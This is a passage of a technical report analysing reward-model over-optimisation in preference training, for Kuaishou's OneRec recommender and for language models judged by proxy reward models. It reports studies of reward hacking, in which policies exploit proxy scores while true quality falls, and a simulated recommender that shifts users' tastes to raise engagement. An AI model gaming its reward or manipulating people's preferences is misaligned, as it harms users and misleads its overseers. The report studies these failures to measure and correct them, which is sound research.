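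Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested repeated DPO without a reward model. They gave a four-billion-parameter language model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained it in cycles. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the original model. This labelling has a constant bias towards the trait, much like a frozen reward model that overrates one kind of video.

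When each cycle continued from the previous model, the trait usually grew or held steady, and in some runs it reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and its growth stopped after the second cycle. The restarted runs still took their preferred answers from the latest model, so biased data alone was generally not enough to make the trait grow. The growth came from further training a model that earlier cycles had already shifted.

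A developer can also retrain the reward model between rounds. The scores then add up in the exponent, giving $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \hat r_t\big)$. If the errors were independent from one round to the next, they would partly cancel while real quality accumulated. In the earlier calculation with normally distributed quality and error, error's share of the rise in the newest reward model's score would fall from $e^2/(q^2+e^2)$ to $e^2/(Tq^2+e^2)$ after $T$ rounds. With $q=e$, it would fall from 50 to 25 per cent after three rounds. But retraining on the same logs would mostly reproduce the same errors, so the benefit depends on collecting new feedback on the policy's current outputs.

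Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds in a controlled setting. A "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters replaced human raters. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons and then trained the policy on the smaller model's scores.

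In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance because the small reward model's scores matched the gold model's more closely. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on the labels from all the rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the newest one, although averaging worked better with larger reward models.

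Results also depended on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable choice. A policy continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model was learning from fresh labels. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement but did not catch up with restarting. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policy's failure partly to a loss of variety in its output, which leaves less to choose from in later rounds.

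OneRec continues training from its last policy and, in the published algorithm, keeps its reward model frozen. This combination is riskier than any that Wolf and colleagues tested, but their policies lacked the restraint of training on real sessions, and their training method was different. Their results are a reason to check OneRec for over-optimisation, but they are not evidence that it has occurred.

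Retraining on what a recommender has shown would also correct overrating better than underrating. If the reward model overrates documentaries about flour mills, the policy will show them, users will swipe them away, and the next reward model can learn from those swipes. If it underrates woodworking videos, the policy will rarely show them, so the logs will contain little data to correct the mistake.

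### When the policy changes the users

So far, $v$ has been fixed, but recommendations can change what people like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them. They compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

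| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The second recommender gained engagement by moving users towards predictable tastes. Its recommendations were worthless by the standards of users' original tastes. The penalty compared users' tastes with their original ones and with those they would have developed under random recommendations.

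Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders against a user model learned from earlier systems' logs, which is closer to OneRec's situation. For the recommender trained without a penalty, the learned model estimated engagement almost perfectly, at 6.49 against a true 6.40. But when the researchers added the values measured by users' original tastes and by their tastes under random recommendations, the estimated total was 7.17 against a true 3.36. Most of that gap came from the tastes under random recommendations. A simulator can therefore predict responses well and still miss most of the harm. The learned model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, estimating its total at 15.15 against a true 15.52.

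These users were all simulated, and the researchers deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. OneRec's reward model also scores one session at a time, so changing someone's tastes over several weeks is not directly rewarded. That makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because the recommender that maximised immediate engagement shifted tastes in the same direction, though by a smaller amount.

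### OneRec's offline results

The main offline comparison in the OneRec paper cannot detect any of these problems, because the reward model that chose the preference pairs also scored the finished recommenders. If the training works, the score should go up whether or not the reward model is right. In the five-round example above, the reward model's score rose from 1.06 to 1.30 while the real value of the recommendations halved.

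| Predicted by the reward model | Without preference training | With repeated preference training | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch score, average | 0.0991 | 0.1025 | +3 |
| Watch score, best | 0.1529 | 0.1933 | +26 |
| Like rate, average | 0.0360 | 0.0397 | +10 |
| Like rate, best | 0.0660 | 0.1203 | +82 |

The paper's text reports gains of 4.04 and 5.43 per cent in the two best scores, but these are differences in percentage points. The best scores rose much more than the averages. This is equally consistent with the policy having found sessions that the reward model greatly overrates and with it having learned to produce a few excellent ones. The reward model's scores cannot distinguish these explanations.

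The live test provides independent evidence. OneRec increased total watch time over Kuaishou's old system by 1.21 per cent without preference training and by 1.68 per cent with it. The pairs therefore appear to have added almost half a percentage point, although the paper gives no margin of error. Average viewing time per video also rose more with the pairs, by 6.56 per cent rather than 5.01.

The watch score is a rescaled prediction for a single session, while total watch time also depends on how often people open the app and how much free time they have. A real improvement in sessions could easily produce a much smaller increase in total viewing, so the small live gain does not show that nearly all of the 26 per cent was error.

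Deng and colleagues conclude from the live results that OneRec has limitations on interactive measures such as likes. That conclusion compares OneRec with the old system, so even alongside the 82 per cent rise in the best predicted like rate, it does not show that the reward model was badly wrong. The paper gives no live like rates with and without preference training, so the pairs could have increased likes while OneRec still lagged behind the old system.

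### A larger predicted gain with almost no live gain

The June 2025 OneRec report gives a more direct comparison of two versions of the policy, both trained to maximise the predicted probability that a user would view a video. In one, the policy from before reinforcement learning generated the training candidates. In the other, known as on-policy training, the current policy generated them, so each update affected what the reward model scored next.

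On-policy training raised the predicted view rate by 5.61 per cent over the other version. In live use, watch time rose by 0.79 per cent, but time in the app rose by only 0.04 per cent, less than the 0.1 per cent gain that the team treats as statistically significant on Kuaishou. The team blames a poorly defined reward, which led to "slight reward hacking". Both versions also reduced the number of videos that people viewed.

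Some gap between predicted and live gains is normal, so it is useful to compare this one with the gaps in the team's other experiments on the same reward. Three of those experiments compared policies with and without reinforcement learning, each using a different number of generated candidates per live request.

| Change to the system | Predicted view rate (%) | Time in the app (percentage points) |
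|---|---|---|
| Adding reinforcement learning, 32 candidates | +8.08 | +0.49 |
| Adding reinforcement learning, 128 candidates | +6.61 | +0.38 |
| Adding reinforcement learning, 512 candidates | +2.05 | +0.09 |
| Switching to on-policy training | +5.61 | +0.04 |

In the first three rows, each 1 per cent rise in the predicted view rate came with roughly 0.04 to 0.06 points of extra time in the app. At that rate, on-policy training should have added about 0.25 to 0.34 points. The shortfall supports the team's explanation, though there are only four comparisons and the report gives no margins of error.

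The experiment does not show which bias was responsible. The reward model may have overestimated how many people would view the videos, which would be simulator bias. Or people may really have viewed a larger share of them without wanting to stay in the app longer, which would be label bias. The rise in watch time suggests that the predictions were at least partly right. Publishing the actual view rates for the two versions would help distinguish between the two biases.

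The reward models at Kuaishou do contain useful information. In another live test in the same report, OneRec's policy alone increased time in the main app by 0.01 per cent over the old system and reduced likes by 2.00 per cent. When a reward model also chose among the policy's candidates, time in the app rose by 0.54 per cent and likes by 2.43 per cent. Selecting from a few hundred candidates optimises less strongly against a reward model than repeated training does, so a reward model can be good enough for selection and still mislead the policy over many rounds.

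### What an independent test needs

The simplest alternative is to test with a different scorer. Zhu and colleagues compared several methods of training an image generator to produce legible text, using text-recognition accuracy as the reward. One method, DiffusionNFT, raised this accuracy from 0.59 to 0.97, but the generator's average score on ImageReward, a human-preference model not used in training, fell from 0.87 to −0.81. The researchers' own method, which holds the policy near the original generator, reached an accuracy of 0.92 and kept the ImageReward score at 0.87. When they let the reference model follow the policy too quickly, the images became plain text on flat backgrounds.

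DiffusionNFT may have fallen partly because it generated images without guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. A third method scored −0.64 without guidance and 0.96 with it.

A second scorer helps only if its errors differ from those of the first, so another model trained on the same Kuaishou logs would be a poor choice. For text, developers can have people compare answers to prompts kept out of training. The nearest equivalent for a recommender is real user responses to randomly chosen videos, but few public datasets contain these.

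An A/B test can measure the error directly if one group receives the policy with preference training, the other receives it without, and both versions have had the same amount of training on logs. The developer should then report the real value of each quantity the reward model predicted. If the predicted like rate rises by 10 per cent and the real one by 2, most of the predicted gain was simulator bias. Because the error can grow with each round, testing only after the first round is not enough. The test should also include measures outside the reward, such as whether people return, and last long enough for changes in taste to appear. Kuaishou has already served both versions of OneRec to users, so it could compare predicted and real likes using data it has probably kept.

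## How watch-time labels are amplified, and what corrects them

Label bias can steer the policy towards the wrong videos even when the reward model predicts every response correctly. At Kuaishou, much of this bias comes from watch time. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored candidates and repeating the training rounds amplify the bias, just as they amplify prediction errors.

Watch time is still worth training on. Every view produces a watch-time label, as *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) points out, while most views produce no like, follow or comment. A reward model can therefore learn a lot about one person's tastes from a few days of viewing. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on OneRec's successor, describes playing time as the densest feedback signal and says it correlates closely with time in the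 app and with seven-day lifetime, a measure of whether people keep coming back.

Those correlations matter commercially, but they are weaker evidence about users' interests. Time in the app and return visits measure use, as watch time does, so a habit people regret would raise all three.

### Longer videos collect more seconds

Zhan and colleagues analysed more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou and found that people spend more time on longer videos. Over 11 months, the videos Kuaishou showed also shifted towards longer ones. The researchers attribute this shift to the platform's goal of maximising watch time. That is plausible, though creators may also have uploaded more long videos, and the published chart omits the absolute numbers.

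Suppose someone enjoys a 30-second video and a two-minute video equally and watches 60 per cent of each. The watch times are 18 and 72 seconds, so a reward model that predicts both perfectly will still mark the longer video as preferred. Even if the viewer loved the shorter video and watched all of it, the watch time for one play would be only 30 seconds, still less than 72.

Best-against-worst selection makes this worse. Watch time is a video's length multiplied by the fraction watched, so log watch time is the sum of log length and log fraction watched. If these two terms vary independently and normally across one user's candidates, and log length has twice the standard deviation of log fraction watched, then by the formula from the section on pair selection, length accounts for 80 per cent of the gap in log watch time between the highest and lowest candidates. Real viewers tend to watch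 a smaller fraction of long videos, which narrows the gap, but the policy will still learn a good deal about length from pairs meant to reflect the user's taste.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect of video length to remove. Someone who watches a 20-minute lecture to the end may well value it more than a 20-second joke. Zhan and colleagues therefore want to keep length's direct effect on watch time, which they consider natural, and remove its effect on which videos the platform shows.

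Their method, D2Q, sorts videos into groups of similar length. Write $\Phi_k(w)$ for the share of views in group $k$ that lasted no longer than $w$ seconds. A model $h$ learns to predict this percentile for user $u$ and video $v$, and the software then converts the prediction back into seconds:

$$h(u,v)\approx\Phi_k(w),\qquad \hat w=\Phi_k^{-1}\big(h(u,v)\big).$$

On 135 million held-out views, a conventional model that predicted watch time in seconds put two videos for the same user in the right order 63.8 per cent of the time. The best version of D2Q, with 30 length groups, reached 66.9 per cent. Predicting percentiles without grouping by length gave 65.6 per cent, so more than half of the improvement came from switching from seconds to percentiles. Even the best version put about a third of pairs in the wrong order, so these predictions are still quite uncertain. Some of the mistakes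 are unavoidable, since a phone call can end a view at any moment.

In a 24-hour live test with more than 15 million users on each version, D2Q increased total watch time by 0.75 per cent over the conventional model. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. Zhan and colleagues do not report whether long videos lost any exposure.

D2Q reduces simulator bias because it predicts watch time more accurately, but it does not reduce label bias. If 18 seconds on the short clip and 72 on the long one are both at the 70th percentile of their groups, the model learns the same target for both. Converting that target back into seconds then puts the longer video ahead again. *DADF* (2026), another method for correcting watch-time predictions, cites several successors to D2Q. One replaces watch time with a "watch-time gain" and another with a "counterfactual watch time".

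### Watching something and wanting more of it

Correcting for length would not help with the clip about removing stains, which people watch to the end and then resent. Researchers have to ask people to find out how common such cases are. The best evidence comes from Twitter and covers engagement in general, not just watching.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; peer-reviewed version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

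The ranking algorithm chose tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Participants wanted its tweets slightly more overall than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that the same kind of ranking increased the time people spent on the site.

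So engagement conflicts with what people say they want mainly in one kind of content. Because of that concentration, the gap would not cancel out in preference training, like the error about documentaries.

Twitter in 2023 was mostly text, and its algorithm combined ten predicted responses, so these figures may not hold for short videos. People may also tell a survey what they think they ought to want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by the survey ratings, anger and hostility fell, but people may have seen more posts that matched their views.

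In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users professed. They describe the misalignment as reflecting tensions within engagement. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately would not remove the misalignment.

### Training on predicted views alone

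The view-rate experiments from the previous section are a rare test of what happens when a recommender is optimized for only one such response. The OneRec team chose view rate as the reward because it corresponds to watch time and time in the app. The table compares the results with Kuaishou's old system. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Candidates per request | Reinforcement learning | Watch time (%) | Videos viewed (%) | Watch time per video (%) |
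|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | no | +1.62 | −4.18 | +6.1 |
| 32 | yes | +3.17 | −9.87 | +14.5 |
| 128 | no | +4.61 | −12.75 | +19.9 |
| 128 | yes | +5.22 | −15.06 | +23.9 |
| 512 | no | +6.32 | −15.54 | +25.9 |
| 512 | yes | +5.88 | −13.88 | +22.9 |

With 128 candidates, people watched for longer but viewed 15 per cent fewer videos. About five sixths of that fall occurred without reinforcement learning, and the fall grew with the number of candidates even for the policy that had received none.

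The *OneRec Technical Report* does not explain how the system chose which candidate to show in this experiment, but it describes an optional step in which a reward model selects from the candidates. If the experiment used that step, the pattern makes sense, because a larger pool contains more videos with a high predicted view rate. Without reinforcement learning, the predicted view rate did rise with the pool, from 0.198 with 32 candidates to 0.244 with 512. Selection and training would then both raise the same reward, and training would matter most when the pool was small. Training more than doubled the fall in videos viewed with 32 candidates, but made the fall slightly smaller with 512.

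The policy's supervised training may also contribute, since it leaves out the half of sessions with the shortest play times. Either way, turning off reinforcement learning would not have prevented most of the fall.

The team treats the fall in videos viewed as a sign that a high view rate does not guarantee good recommendations, though the fall isn't necessarily bad, because people who find something good stop swiping. Time in the app supports the team's caution, since it rose by only 1.49 per cent with 128 candidates and reinforcement learning, while watch time rose by 5.22 per cent. Much of the extra watching therefore probably replaced other things people do in the app. The team gives no video lengths, so it is unclear whether the recommended videos were longer or people watched more of each one.

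Watch time could rise further without a larger fall in videos viewed. When the team generated the training candidates by beam search instead of random sampling, the gain in watch time rose from 4.45 to 5.35 per cent, while the fall in videos viewed shrank from 13.6 to 13.3 per cent.

### One score from many responses

OneRec's team replaced the single reward with the P-Score, which combines several responses. Recommender developers have long done this by adding up predicted clicks, likes, comments and watch time with weights set by hand. The team argues that such weights are hard to tune and are the same for everyone. For the P-Score, separate parts of a neural network learn to predict each response. A final part takes their internal results, together with information about the user and the video, and produces one number $p$ between 0 and 1. Its loss is

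$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_k w_k\big[y_k\log p+(1-y_k)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the user gave response $k$ (a view, a long view, a like and so on) and $w_k$ is a weight that the developers choose.

All the responses share the same $p$, so the best value has a simple form. Setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives

$$p^*=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,P(y_k=1\mid u,v)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

This is a weighted average of the response probabilities, with the same weights $w_k$ for every user. A real network only approximates this average, and the approximation may differ between users. But as long as the weights are the same for everyone, further personalisation does not reduce the loss, and developers still decide how many views a like is worth.

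| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a view (%) | 90 | 80 |
| Probability of a long view (%) | 60 | 50 |
| Probability of a like (%) | 2 | 8 |
| P-Score with equal weights (%) | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| P-Score with five times the weight on likes (%) | 22.9 | 24.3 |

With equal weights, video A wins even though people are four times as likely to like video B. Likes are so rare that they hardly affect the average unless the developers give them extra weight. The team adjusted the weights until the P-Score predicted all the responses better, measured by how well it ranked videos that received a response above those that did not. This measure tests prediction and does not show which weights serve users best.

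In live tests, adding the P-Score reward to OneRec raised watch time by 0.21 per cent on Kuaishou's main app and by 0.71 per cent on Kuaishou Lite. Time in the app rose by 0.26 and 0.22 per cent respectively, and the number of videos viewed by 0.17 and 0.35 per cent. Reinforcement learning with the view-rate reward and 128 candidates had raised watch time by about 0.6 per cent but cut videos viewed by 2.6 per cent. The two experiments used different training settings, but their opposite effects on videos viewed suggest that a mixed reward prevents the policy from increasing watch time at the expense of other measures.

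The P-Score corrects label bias only where the responses disagree. A video that people watch to the end but never like or share will rank lower, but one that makes them angry enough to comment may rank higher. Simulator bias remains because the reward still comes from predictions.

### Content farms

A mixed reward can fail to limit videos from what the OneRec team calls viral content farms. These accounts mostly repost and cut up other people's videos, and the quality varies. OneRec beat Kuaishou's old system on several business measures, but without a separate filter it showed many more of these videos than the old system did.

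The team's remedy is to lower the reward for content-farm videos when their share exceeds a target $f$. The software multiplies each one's P-Score by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.8$, a content-farm video that scored 0.9 drops to 0.72 and loses to an ordinary video at 0.75. Better content-farm videos still outscore worse ones, so the policy continues to learn which of them people prefer.

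This cut the exposure of content-farm videos by 9.59 per cent, while watch time and time in the app held steady. The team does not say how much that exposure had risen, so the cut may have reversed only part of the increase. The steady watch time suggests that people watched the replacements for about as long. If so, watch time could not have distinguished the two kinds of video. The experiment also does not establish that users were better off. The team reports no survey of viewers, and its stated concern is the health of the platform.

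Multiplying the scores of content-farm candidates by 0.8 has no effect when all of a user's candidates come from content farms, because OneRec's reinforcement learning standardises rewards within each user's group of candidates. The penalty works only when the policy also generates candidates from other sources for that user. It also requires someone to have identified the content farms, so any faults nobody has noticed remain in the reward.

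### Playing time against videos of similar length

OneRec-V2 goes further than D2Q in removing the effect of length, since it never converts the percentile back into seconds. It compares each play with the same user's earlier plays of videos of similar length. The software sorts videos into buckets by the logarithm of their length $d$:

$$k(d)=\lfloor\log_c d\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the base $c$ sets how wide the buckets are. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to $d$ for numerical stability.) With $c=2$, each bucket covers videos up to twice as long as its shortest. Write $P_{u,k}$ for the user's past playing times in bucket $k$. A new play lasting $p$ seconds then gets the score

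$$q=\frac{\big|\{p_j\in P_{u,k}: p_j\le p\}\big|}{|P_{u,k}|},$$

which is the share of those earlier plays that lasted no longer.

| | Recipe clip | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Playing time | 20 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Bucket with $c=2$ | 16 to 32 seconds | 128 to 256 seconds |
| Earlier plays in the bucket | 10 | 10 |
| of which no longer than this one | 8 | 4 |
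| Score $q$ | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The documentary has a much longer raw playing time, but the clip has a higher $q$. Training then treats the top quarter of plays in each batch as positive examples, with a reward of +1. If the cut-off is 0.75, the clip qualifies and the documentary gets 0. A video gets −1 if the user presses "dislike", however long it played. All other plays get 0, so there is no penalty when someone swipes a video away after one second.

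If a user's new plays resemble the old ones, about a quarter of the plays in every bucket will qualify. The positive examples then have the same mix of lengths as the videos the user was shown, so the reward no longer pushes the policy towards longer ones. This doesn't correct exposure bias, however. If earlier recommenders showed too many long videos, as Zhan and colleagues believe, too many of the positive examples will still be long.

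The correction also removes real tastes. If a viewer watches most documentaries to the end and swipes away nearly every short clip, the reward marks the best quarter of the documentaries and the best quarter of the clips as equally good, although the viewer clearly prefers documentaries. That preference is the direct effect of length that Zhan and colleagues wanted to keep. The value of $q$ is also coarse for users with little history in a bucket, since after two earlier plays it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

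The stain-removal clip still gets a high $q$, because a viewer who waits for the trick watches it for longer than most clips of its length. The reward is then +1 unless the viewer presses "dislike". The percentile corrects for duration bias, but it doesn't show whether the viewer was glad to have watched. The OneRec-V2 paper acknowledges a related limit, that a fixed rule links short-term playing time to long-term value and the model does not learn to optimise that value directly.

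With this reward, OneRec-V2 increased time spent in the app in live tests, but none of its tests used raw playing time as the reward, so the contribution of the length correction is unknown.

### Asking users whether they are satisfied

The remaining option is to ask users directly. In January 2026, Kuaishou researchers described EASQ, a method that trains a recommender on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears at the bottom of the screen only after users have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. They can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" while the video plays.

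The app surveys users about roughly 0.5 per cent of views, and they answer fewer than 2 per cent of the questions, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. OneRec trains on about 18 billion samples a day. If each were one view, these rates would give at most 1.8 million answers a day from some 400 million daily users, or about one per person every seven months. That is plenty for estimating which kinds of video disappoint people in general, but very little for learning one person's taste.

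EASQ is designed to keep the behavioural data from outweighing the few questionnaire answers. It adds a small set of parameters and a separate network that learn only from the questionnaire. The main model can use what they learn, but its training on behaviour cannot overwrite them. EASQ then trains the main model with a DPO loss on pairs in which the preferred video received a better answer than the rejected one. Users supplied the judgements, so these pairs are not synthetic, although each user judged one video at a time.

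The questionnaire network, which updates continuously, replaces the reference model, but it has little influence at the researchers' setting of $\beta=0.1$. The push on a pair is proportional to $\sigma\big(\beta(g_{\text{ref}}-g)\big)$, where $g$ is the gap between the two videos' log scores in the main model and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap in the questionnaire network. This factor is 0.57 when $g$ is 3 below $g_{\text{ref}}$ and 0.43 when it is 3 above, so the push depends mostly on the answers themselves.

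The researchers tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1 per cent of the main traffic, in two parts of a short-video platform. They ran it in a conventional ranking model, which chooses among existing candidates, not in OneRec.

| Change with EASQ (%) | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93 | +0.53 |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65 | −1.13 |
| Watch time | +0.56 | +0.46 |
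| Time in the app | +0.40 | +0.34 |
| Videos viewed | +0.63 | +0.84 |
| Seven-day lifetime | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The improvements in satisfaction are small, but watch time and the number of videos viewed also rose, so correcting the label at this strength did not reduce engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes the gains as statistically significant but gives no margins of error. The live test also compared the whole package with the existing model, so some of the gain may come from the extra parameters. In offline tests, removing the DPO loss made the results worse, but removing the small set of added parameters had a larger effect.

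Of the repairs discussed here, EASQ addresses label bias most directly, but the answers it collects can also be biased. The few people who respond may differ from those who don't. People who swipe away within seconds usually never see the question, so the clearest failures are missing from the answers. The question can also come too early. Someone halfway through the stain-removal clip is still waiting for the trick and may well tap "satisfied". An answer given during a video also cannot capture regret about a whole evening of watching.

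The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with behaviour and found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called dissatisfying. This is some evidence that the question works. It also means that behaviour is a fair guide much of the time, and that the questionnaire adds information only where the two disagree.

To label OneRec's pairs with such answers, a reward model would have to predict them for each candidate session. Some earlier recommenders similarly predict missing satisfaction ratings from users' behaviour. The predicted label would be closer to what users value, but the model would have far fewer examples to learn from, so simulator bias could easily grow. If the model predicted satisfaction mostly from watch time, much of the original label bias would also return.

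## The same fault in language models trained on machine-judged pairs

Kuaishou cannot observe how much a viewer valued a video, so its experiments reveal the reward model's errors only indirectly. Language-model researchers can avoid this problem with the kind of experiment that Wolf and colleagues ran. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the user, and a smaller proxy model is trained on the gold model's labels and used to guide the policy. Because the gold model can score any answer, researchers can compare the gain the proxy predicts with the gain in the gold model's score.

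### A gold model in place of the user

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers then optimised against each proxy, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

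Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. These curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. Setting the slopes to zero gives the peaks. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$.

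In the earlier calculation with independent, normally distributed errors, error made up a fixed share of every increase in score, but real quality still rose. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and point out that it cannot produce the fall in the gold score. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

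Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The researchers warn that this last result may be sensitive to the training settings.

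These experiments measure only what this report calls simulator bias, because they treat the gold score as the truth. They may understate that bias, because the gold model and the proxies had similar architectures and any mistake they shared counted as a correct judgement. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between the models among the reasons their results might not transfer to real users.

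### How much data the proxy needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on $M$ comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, and looked for the highest gold score it could deliver. With the smallest proxy and best-of-$n$ selection, the peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 80 per cent for $\sqrt M$.

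Improvement along this curve is slow. Doubling the data from 600 to 1,200 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 0.13, and doubling it from 150,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.10. The later doubling therefore gives about three quarters of the benefit but requires 250 times as many new comparisons. The rule still fitted well when random noise changed a third of the labels, although plain $\log M$ then fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

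Their theory also links the data to the amount of optimisation. In a simplified model with normally distributed gold scores, the gain can be no larger than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

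These comparisons all come from the gold model, which stands in for the user. Synthetic pairs labelled by the proxy add nothing to $M$ because they contain no new information about what the user wants. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, so the rule has yet to be tested on DPO.

### Over-optimisation under DPO-type losses

DPO can over-optimise even when no separate reward model judges the pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss is zero once the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin. For each method, they tried seven values of $\beta$ to vary how far the policy could move. GPT-4 compared the models'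 summaries with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. The policies allowed to move furthest often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. Win rates fell less with IPO than with DPO or SLiC, which is consistent with the fixed target in IPO's loss. They fell most for the smallest model. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

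People had labelled these pairs, so the experiment does not measure how much damage a biased reward model does. It does show that removing the reward model would not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. This is partly because the pairs do not constrain most possible answers (see the section on training losses).

GPT-4 is also an imperfect substitute for human readers. Its biases as a judge could partly explain why the win rate fell, but they would not easily explain why it rose first.

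### An accurate judge can train a worse policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports the gold-model experiment closest to OneRec's method. The researchers used DPO to train story-writing models on pairs that a machine judge had marked. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model using Reddit votes on human-written stories, and it agreed with 79 per cent of held-out votes. They then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the gold model's labels. During DPO training, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders to reduce position bias.

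Some judges gave their verdict directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak gold-model rating. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67 per cent of comparisons.

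The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. However, the same pattern appeared within the reasoning kind. A reasoning judge saved partway through training, at 79.2 per cent accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge at 82.3 per cent. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor way to choose a judge, because the policy soon writes stories unlike those in the set.

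Over-optimisation was easy to see in some runs. With one trained reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. A policy that used an untrained version of the same judge finished at 542. Stopping at the peak would have made the trained judge a much better choice, but finding the peak required the gold model. Across the eight comparisons, policies fell from their peak by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with direct ones.

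Weakening the constraint on the policy did not always make results worse. In a separate test with a direct judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 378 to 1,122. This is consistent with the earlier calculations, in which a small $\beta$ amplifies real quality as well as error. The runs were short, and the policies were probably still improving when they ended. Larger judges also helped. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak of 1,719 when trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge, compared with 1,488 with a judge its own size.

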